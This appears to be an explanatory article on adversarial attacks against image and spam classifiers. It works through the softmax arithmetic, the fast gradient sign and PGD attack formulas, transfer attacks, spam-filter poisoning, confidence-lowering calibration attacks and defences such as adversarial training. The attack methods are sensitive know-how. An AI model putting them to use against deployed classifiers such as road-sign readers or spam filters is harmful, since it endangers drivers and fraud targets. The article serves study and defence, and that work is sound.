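# Adversarial perturbations that lower classifier confidence, and what adversarial training changes in the physical world

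## What a classifier's confidence is and what counts as an attack on it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It might sort email into spam and legitimate mail, or pictures of road signs into stop, yield and speed limit. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. A classifier gives each answer with a confidence, a score usually between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input, meant to make the classifier give a wrong answer or give the right one with less confidence.

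Research on these attacks often discusses two cases. In one, a spammer rewords an email until a spam filter scores it as ordinary mail and delivers it. In the other, someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and an image model labels it as a different sign, although any passing driver can still recognize it. Spammers reword emails to make money, while the stop sign case comes from researchers. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign were enough to fool a road-sign classifier.

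Fraudulent emails that reach their targets can cost them money. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses over email as a manager or supplier, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing that year. Both totals include every reported case, whether or not a filter was in place, so they don't show how much of this fraud resulted from evading a filter.

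Missing a stop sign can be fatal. The US Federal Highway Administration's page *About Intersection Safety* reports 12,036 deaths in intersection crashes in 2022, of which 4,204 happened at traffic signals. That leaves about 7,800 at intersections with a stop sign, a yield sign or no control. These figures are not evidence that an altered sign has ever caused a crash. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. That is a fair reason to treat sign readers, whose attackers are mostly hypothetical, differently from spam filters, which are attacked every day.

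Either setting is high-consequence because an error can do serious harm and a machine, or a person in a hurry, acts on the output. A car's controller uses the output to decide whether to brake, and a busy accounts clerk assumes that any message in the inbox has passed a check. A photo album that files a dog under "cat" meets neither condition. Human review weakens the second condition, because someone examines the output before acting on it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes its uncertain cases to security analysts, so a doubtful score there makes work for an analyst before it can lead to anyone losing their savings.

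### From raw scores to confidences

A neural network classifier does not produce confidences directly. Its last layer computes one raw score per class, often called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into confidences. If the raw scores for n classes are z₁ to zₙ, the confidence in class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

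The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the result, for a network trained in the usual way, as a distribution over the possible labels given the input.

Suppose a model knows three signs. The scores below are invented, but the arithmetic is softmax as any image classifier would apply it.

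| Picture | Raw scores (stop, speed limit, yield) | Confidences (stop, speed limit, yield) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered stop sign | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | Stop |
| Slightly perturbed | 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | Stop |
| Perturbed further | 2.6, 2.9, 1.0 | 0.392, 0.529, 0.079 | Speed limit |

For the unaltered sign, exp(4), exp(2) and exp(1) are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. They sum to 64.7, and 54.6 divided by 64.7 is 0.844.

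The confidences depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The ratio of two confidences is the exponential of the gap between their scores, so a perturbation can reduce the confidence in "stop" by lowering its score or by raising a competitor's.

The confidences also have to add up to 1, whatever the input. Given a picture of a mailbox, this model still divides all its confidence among three road signs. A high value for "stop sign" therefore means only that the picture looks more like a stop sign than like the other two signs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, recount an extreme case in which a network labelled an image full of noise as a television, with high confidence. Softmax also doesn't guarantee calibration,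 which would mean that the model is right 84% of the time when it reports 0.84.

With two classes the formula gets simpler. Give spam the score a and legitimate mail the score b, and divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(a). The confidence in spam becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = a − b

This is the logistic function. It is nearly a straight line around z = 0 and flattens out at both ends, so an attack can substantially shrink the gap between the raw scores while the reported confidence stays high. Cutting the gap from 6 to 4 lowers the confidence only from 0.998 to 0.982, but the same cut from 2 to 0 lowers it from 0.881 to 0.5, a drop of 38 percentage points.

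### Thresholds and detectors

The simplest way to use these numbers is to take the class with the highest confidence. Many systems add a decision threshold, a value that the confidence must reach before the system acts. SpamBayes, an early statistical spam filter, has two thresholds. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that the filter computes a spam score for the message and compares it with both thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

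If the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.3, for example, a message that scored 0.95 before rewording and 0.75 after it moves from the junk folder to the unsure pile, although 0.75 still leans towards spam. Similarly, "stop" remains the top answer for the slightly perturbed stop sign in the table, at 0.574, but a system that ignored answers below 0.7 would ignore it. In both cases, the threshold turns a loss of confidence into different behaviour. The operator can't solve this simply by lowering the junk threshold, because a filter that junks mail on weaker evidence will also junk more legitimate mail.

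A camera on a car captures whole scenes rather than neat pictures of road signs. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes classifiers from detectors. A classifier takes an image and produces a label. A detector has to find the regions of the image worth labelling, draw a box around each and label every box, with "background" as one of the options. Researchers therefore grade a detector on where it puts the boxes as well as on the labels. They usually measure placement by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the area the two cover together.

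Lu and colleagues thought the difference between classifiers and detectors mattered a great deal for attacks. They argued that a program that classifies close-cropped pictures of signs is useful only as part of a detector. Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so a pattern on a sign would have to work at many offsets and sizes. When they ran two standard detectors on pictures and videos of altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier, both detectors found the signs about as well as they found unaltered ones. They concluded that there was no evidence, at that time, of a physical pattern that could fool a detector. That conclusion has not lasted, as NIST lists a later attack, ShapeShifter, designed to fool detectors. But NIST also calls detectors the harder target, because the attack has to succeed in multiple boxes at different scales.

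A detector normally discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, so an attack that only lowers confidence can remove a sign from the output without making the detector mistake it for another sign.

### What an attacker wants, knows and may change

Papernot and colleagues list confidence reduction first among an attacker's goals, before the various kinds of wrong answer. An attacker with this goal wants to lower the confidence in the right class, even if that class still scores highest. The 0.574 stop sign meets this goal. An untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong answer, needs some other class to overtake the right one. A targeted attack is stricter and needs one particular wrong class to score highest, for instance "speed limit" and not "yield".

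Most of the literature is about attacks that make a classifier give wrong answers. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) listed confidence reduction as an attack goal but remarked that researchers had not explored it. One likely reason is that accuracy, the standard measure, counts only whether the top answer is right, so the drop in confidence from 0.844 to 0.574 would not affect it.

Which errors count depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues give the example of someone defending a malware scanner, who may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Much early work on images looked for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer. Biggio and Roli argue in *Wild Patterns* (2017) that this is the wrong test for security, because a real attacker will use as much change as the situation allows to push the model's confidence in the wrong answer as high as possible.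 This seems right for spam, since a sender gains nothing by making a message only barely pass the filter. The smallest flipping change is still useful for measuring how sensitive a model is.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its internal parameters, and can compute exactly how each change to the input affects the scores. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the resulting labels, sometimes with confidences. Without access to the model's parameters, an attacker can use a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a surrogate, a model of their own that does a similar job, and trying it on the target. Results vary widely. Szegedy and colleagues computed altered handwritten digits on each of six small models and fed them to the other five, and the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

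Biggio and Roli doubt that pure black-box attacks exist, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess from its purpose what kind of pictures it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

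Then there are limits on the change itself. Without them the problem is trivial, since anyone can make a model stop seeing a stop sign by replacing the picture with one of a tree. The commonest limit in research on images is the L∞ bound (read "L-infinity"). If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, it requires

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a bound of ε = 8 lets an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every pixel at once, and a person may still not notice.

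The rule is precise, which makes it good for mathematics and for comparing defences, but Carlini and colleagues concede that it does not match real threats well. A vandal can cover a small part of a sign with any colours, but cannot tint every point of a street scene by three per cent. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, draw the same contrast between their own method, which changed all the pixels slightly, and an attack on face recognition that greatly changed only the pixels on a pair of eyeglass frames.

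Attacks confined to part of an image are limited in how much area they cover and how suspicious they look. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, require that an attack be feasible on the real object and arouse little suspicion. Stickers on a stop sign pass for ordinary vandalism, but a printed poster over the whole sign does not. The eyeglass frames in their tests took up 6.5% of the image. They call such attacks "physically realizable" because they simulated the stickers and frames in digital images, leaving out printing and changes in viewpoint.

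An attack on a text or malware classifier must preserve the input's meaning or function. A spam message can change a great deal as long as the reader still gets the sales pitch, and a malicious program must still do its damage however it is disguised. This limit is much harder to write as a formula than a bound on pixel changes.

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input at the time of use and leaves the model alone. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds material to the training data. Evasion and poisoning have both worked against the spam filter SpamBayes in the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes a poisoning experiment in which the filter trained on attack messages that raised the spam scores of ordinary words. Afterwards, it was more likely to mark legitimate mail as spam.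 The attack did not depend on disguising any individual message, and a defence against evasion would not detect it because the damage was in the model.

Evasion research began with spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few wording changes could get spam past simple filters that add up a weight for each word. In 2013 two groups, one around Battista Biggio and the other around Christian Szegedy, independently showed that more complex models could also be fooled, though researchers had hoped they would hold up better. Both groups found the perturbation by using the model's own gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli, they had been trying to understand what image networks learn and expected that changing the answer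 would take visible changes to the object or its background. The changes turned out to be almost invisible. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. The eyeglass frames appeared the same year, and the stickered stop sign a year later.

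## Why a small change can lower the score of the right answer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found almost invisible input changes that altered a network's answer. Arithmetic on a much simpler model, the linear classifier, makes this less surprising. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a raw score. The logistic function turns that score into a confidence.

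### Three thousand tiny shifts

A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 3,072 inputs, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier decides whether the picture shows a stop sign. To keep the sums easy, suppose every weight is either 0.03 or −0.03 and a certain stop sign gets a raw score of 2, which means a confidence of 88%.

An attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The most damaging choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each of these changes takes slightly less than 0.001 off the score. That is trivial, but there are 3,072 of them and they all push the score the same way:

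3,072 × 0.03 × 8/255 ≈ 2.89

The raw score falls from 2 to about −0.89, and the confidence from 88% to 29%. (This assumes that no value starts so close to 0 or 1 that it has no room to move.)

Now suppose the attacker flips a coin for each value to decide whether to raise or lower it by 8/255. The pixels change by just as much as before, but about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net effect, measured as a standard deviation, is

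√3,072 × 0.03 × 8/255 ≈ 0.05

and the confidence usually stays within about one percentage point of 88%.

With n inputs, weights of size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the worst change shifts the score by εmn, while a random change typically shifts it by εm√n. The ratio between them is √n, which is about 55 for 3,072 inputs and grows with the number of inputs.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image research, has 150,528 inputs, 49 times as many. Models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, so suppose each weight is a seventh as large. A random change still moves the score by about 0.05, but the worst change moves it by about 20. The weights would have to shrink by a factor of 49 to keep the worst shift at 2.89.

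This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, each in the direction that hurt the classifier most, raised the error rate to 99%. People could still read the digits, and the added pattern did not look like a 3 or a 7.

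### Finding the worst direction in a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of such weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. Szegedy and colleagues had no formula for the worst change to its input, so they picked an image and a wrong label and used a standard optimization algorithm to search for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. They succeeded with every image they tried. For example, the image network AlexNet classified quite different photographs as ostriches after changes too small to notice.

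Small changes chosen using a linear model's weights add up in its score, while random changes mostly cancel out. The results on handwritten digits in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" fit this explanation. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

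Depth can worsen the problem, because each layer may magnify the change it receives from the previous one. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this magnification for each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. They stress that a large upper limit doesn't prove that any input reaches it. But AlexNet lacks the guarantee of stability that a small limit would have provided.

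A faster way to find a harmful change is to use the loss, the number that training reduces. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the right class. In the stop sign example, it is 0.13 at 88% confidence and 1.24 at 29%. Whenever this loss rises, confidence in the right class falls, whether or not the classifier's answer changes.

During training, the network's weights are adjusted to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. Both use a gradient, which is a list of slopes. The gradient with respect to the picture has one slope per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds all these slopes in a single backward pass through the network.

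If g₁ to gₙ are the slopes and δ₁ to δₙ the changes to the input, then for small changes

new loss ≈ old loss + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is the same kind of sum as in the linear classifier, with slopes in place of weights. If no δ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method:

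x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its right label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. For the linear stop sign classifier, the formula gives exactly the worst change found above.

This is only an approximation for a neural network, because the slopes change as the picture changes. Even so, after one step with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

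Several small steps usually do better than one large one, because the attacker can recompute the slopes after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which brings any value that has moved too far back to the nearest permitted one. On the 0 to 255 scale with a bound of 8, a pixel that started at 120 and has drifted to 131 goes back to 128. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

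A search like this can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though another picture within the bound has a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. The experiment can't rule out a rare picture with a much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

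### Why a perturbation often works on another model

An attacker without the target's parameters can't compute its gradient, but can use the gradient of a surrogate model instead. In the stop sign example, suppose both models have weights of size 0.03, and the attacker uses the signs of the surrogate's weights to choose the direction of each change. A change lowers the target's score if the two models' weights have the same sign at that input, and raises it if they don't. If the signs agree for 90% of the inputs, the score falls by 2.31 and the target's confidence drops from 88% to 42%. At 60% agreement, the score falls by only 0.58 and the confidence is still 81%. At 50%, which random signs would give on average, the score doesn't change.

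Goodfellow and colleagues think that real models largely agree, because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights. They tested this by computing altered digits on one neural network and feeding them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored template. When the original network and the classifier being tested were both wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the original network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The difference fits their explanation, though they acknowledge that the explanation doesn't account for every shared mistake.

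An attack can transfer between networks trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The smallest changes that fooled the first network made the second misclassify 5.9% of the images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network got 43% wrong, compared with 2.7% for equally strong noise. An attack that only just succeeds on the surrogate may therefore fail on the target.

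Whether a change that fools one network also fools others depends partly on the method of attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for changes that would fool one network but leave the answers of ten similar networks correct. These changes worked on the first network 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network that played no part in the search, they produced the intended wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. So a network can have weaknesses of its own as well as ones it shares with others, and ordinary gradient attacks often find the shared ones.

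### What causes the weakness

A large enough neural network could in principle give the right answer for every training picture and every slightly altered version of it. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, and researchers still disagree about why.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed them to near-linearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, but small changes then add up as they do in a linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit step by step along the gradient-sign direction, the raw scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled a wide stretch rather than isolated pockets. The RBF network, which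 is far from linear, still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%.

Near-linearity explains why one step can lower the score so much, but it can't be the whole cause. If networks were really close to linear within the bound, PGD would gain little over the single step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites PGD's clear advantage as evidence that curvature matters too. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed only that linear behaviour was the primary cause, and their concession about shared mistakes allows for other causes.

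#### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over pictures x is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average remains positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. The shape of a dog's ears might be a robust feature. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of dogs could be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over other useful ones.

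In their best-known experiment, they altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A fixed rule matched each original class to a new one. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%. Only the perturbations linked pictures to labels in a way that would help with ordinary pictures, so the perturbations towards "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

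They also used an adversarially trained network to build a new training set in which, as far as possible, only the features that network used still predicted the label. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that did well on both clean and attacked pictures. Ordinary training on a set built the same way from an ordinary network produced good accuracy on clean pictures but almost no robustness.

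In one version of the relabelling experiment, the researchers chose the new labels at random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, and estimated that these could explain at least 23.5% out of an accuracy of 88%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* by pointing to the version that assigned labels by a fixed rule. In that version, the robust features still indicate the original class, so a network that relied on them would learn to call dogs cats and do badly on real pictures. This answers the objection well, but it also makes the 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-rule version better evidence than the higher accuracies with random labels.

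Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations that did not transfer to other networks, the new network got only 2.5% of real pictures right, against 23.7% with ordinary PGD. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist but claim that fixing them would not be enough, because attackers could still exploit the fragile features. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing useful. They also cite their own finding that transfer attacks more often fooled the network designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures.

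#### Too little data, or too much space

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can separate black from white even if an attacker shifts every pixel almost all the way to mid-grey. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A shift about a ninetieth the size of the one the linear rule can withstand then changed the network's answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust early in training, before it had memorized the wrong labels. Overfitting to a limited, noisy sample is therefore enough to cause the weakness, but it does not explain the relabelling experiment, where the perturbations helped a new network classify pictures it had never processed.

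Ordinary training on the pictures that Ilyas and colleagues built gave a fairly robust network, even though those pictures had as many pixels as the originals. This is evidence against the simplest form of the idea, which other researchers have argued for, that adversarial examples are unavoidable when inputs have thousands of dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues base their argument on the size of the class rather than the size of the picture. They considered every possible image, including meaningless noise, that a network labels as, say, "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence was high enough. Then they measured the set's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the samples vary. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10,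 compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

A sheet of paper leaves most points in a room far away, while a block of foam that nearly fills the room is close to all of them. In the same way, a "cat" region that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any picture of a dog. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a region shaped like an ellipsoid. If the space has D dimensions and the region d, the average squared distance from a random point to the region is about

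(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on how wide the region is

In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional regions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. For a picture of this size, a bound of 8/255 permits a squared distance of at most about 3. Even 50 is well above that, so the ellipsoid illustrates the trend but not the full weakness of real networks.

They then compared 18 actual networks. The more robust ones had regions of lower dimension that were further from random starting points, though the most robust networks still had an effective dimension of about 250. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that smaller regions make a network more robust. Adversarial training might shrink the regions only as a by-product of making the network robust. Testing this would require shrinking the regions by other means and checking whether robustness increases.

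#### Features that share space

Research on the insides of networks suggests another possible explanation. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if it gives each its own direction and lets the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The features seldom interfere with each other because few are present in any one picture. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, until their combined interference changes the feature that matters for the classification. The effect is again a sum of tiny shifts, this time inside the network. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed this link between superposition and adversarial attacks in 2022 and demonstrated such attacks on small artificial models.

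Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended that work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using artificial models with 20 units and 100 features. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In a real image network, they found that attacked pictures activated up to 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

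In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small models to calculate which perturbation should work best. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The success rate of attacks transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature arrangements became more similar. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary, and present it as a complement to the older explanations.

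*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to the account by Ilyas and colleagues. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space, so they overlap less. In an artificial dataset whose designers chose the fragile features in advance, the network dropped exactly those features. The same check is not yet possible for photographs of road signs, because nobody has a list of their fragile features.

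## Attacks that lower confidence without changing the answer

An attack can do harm even if the model's answer stays right. Suppose a car's sign detector reports only signs that score at least 0.5, and a perturbation lowers a stop sign's score from 0.82 to 0.46. The detector then reports nothing, so the car's software gets the same output as it would on a road without a stop sign.

Suppose a hospital's classifier classifies 1,000 scans a day, and every case with a confidence under 0.9 goes to a doctor. On a normal day that is 150 cases, which take 10 hours at four minutes each. If an attacker lowers the scores until 700 cases fall below 0.9, the doctors have almost 47 hours of work, even though the classifier's answers haven't changed. They will have to hurry or keep patients waiting.

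Abstention, when a model declines to answer, is useful only if it is fairly rare. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) reports its main results only for rejecting up to half of the cases, because hospitals are unlikely to want to reject large fractions.

### Measuring calibration

The hospital's rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, so that 90% of its answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard way to estimate it. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger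 bins more weight:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 pictures in two bins. The attack lowers every confidence by 0.3 and changes no answers.

| Pictures | Share right | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
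| 40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Before the attack, the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. After the attack, it is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.28, while accuracy stays at 85%.

A model with a low ECE can still fail to give wrong answers lower scores than right ones. If it got 85 of 100 pictures right and reported 0.85 for all of them, its ECE would be zero, but its scores wouldn't help decide which pictures a doctor should check. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, using coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If the ranking is good, selective risk falls as the model abstains more. Averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage gives a single number for the quality of the ranking.

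### How far an attack can move the scores

Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack to disrupt the ranking of answers by confidence. It lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, without changing any answer. They tested it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network, EfficientNet-B0, classified 77.7% of the photographs correctly with or without the attack. In a white-box attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.5% of its range, the network's average selective risk rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. If a user had kept only the most confident fifth of the answers, almost all of them would have been wrong. The network's errors, about 22% of all answers, were enough to fill that fifth. When the attackers had to use surrogate models instead, with the same limit on pixel changes, the average selective risk was 18.5%.

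Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this attack has a practical weakness, because the attacker has to know which answers are right. They suggest that the attacker could make a good guess using another accurate model. An attacker who only wants to lower every confidence score doesn't need this information.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested that simpler attack, among others, on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In their main tests, a black-box attacker could see the model's scores. On German road signs, one of their three datasets, ResNet-50's average confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.59 and its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.396, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. The transformer's average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.50, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably have discarded many of the signs. The images were digital pictures of single signs, not views of a road through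 a camera.

Raising confidence did little harm on the road signs because both models were already confident and usually right. It was also harder. For signs that ResNet-50 scored at about 0.9, lowering the score by 0.1 took 12 queries on average, while raising it by about as much took 98. Softmax explains at least part of the difference. With two classes, the gap between the raw scores must change by 0.81 to lower confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, but by 2.40 to raise it from 0.9 to 0.99.

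Obadinma and colleagues also combined the two directions, as Galil and El-Yaniv had done, and worked out the most damage that this can do. If a model with K classes gets a share q of its answers right, the highest possible ECE is

(1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

The first term covers wrong answers given with a confidence of 1. The second covers right answers given with a confidence of 1/K, the lowest a top answer can have. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the limit is 0.99, and the attack reached 0.61.

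Confidence attacks can be harder to detect than ordinary ones, since they don't need to push the picture into another class. One published detection method was 98% accurate at spotting an ordinary query attack on the road signs, but only 79% accurate when the attack just lowered confidence. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy fell from 98% to 65.5%. The attacks also transferred between models to some extent. White-box perturbations computed on the transformer lowered ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.92 to 0.73.

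### Defences and guarantees

Obadinma and colleagues tried the combined attack against a range of defences. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on the road signs:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 |
| Adversarial training on ordinary attacks | 96.2% | 0.017 | 0.160 |
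| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 96.8% | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.097 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 97.2% | 0.023 | 0.071 |

Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a model, divides all the raw scores by one constant. It barely helped, because a constant chosen on clean pictures doesn't suit attacked ones. Adversarial Attack Against Attackers adjusts the reported scores to mislead anyone who uses queries to find a perturbation, so it should do little against an attacker who has the model itself.

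Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues devised, raises low confidences into a narrow, high range. This lowers the ECE because the model is nearly always right. But the answers stay in much the same order of confidence, so the wrong answers that the attack pushed to the top remain there. The method would shorten the doctors' queue without making it any better at catching errors.

Adversarial training gives mixed results. In tests by Emde and colleagues on ImageNet, an attack raised an ordinary network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%, but an adversarially trained network's only from 9.0% to 13.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, the adversarially trained network's error was 20.7% before any attack, higher than the ordinary network's 18.8% under attack. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant benefit, but their network was trained with a variant of adversarial training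 meant to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, so this was a weak test. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) points out that adversarial training doesn't directly train how a network ranks uncertain cases, and this ranking can get worse even as robust accuracy improves.

A defence that withstands known attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers try to calculate a limit that no attack of a given size can exceed. Emde and colleagues start from a smoothed classifier, which combines a network's answers on many noisy copies of a picture. Earlier work had derived limits on how far a small perturbation can move such a classifier's confidence. Emde and colleagues search within those limits for the combination of confidences that gives the highest ECE. The search is approximate, so the result is an estimate of the worst case and not a strict bound.

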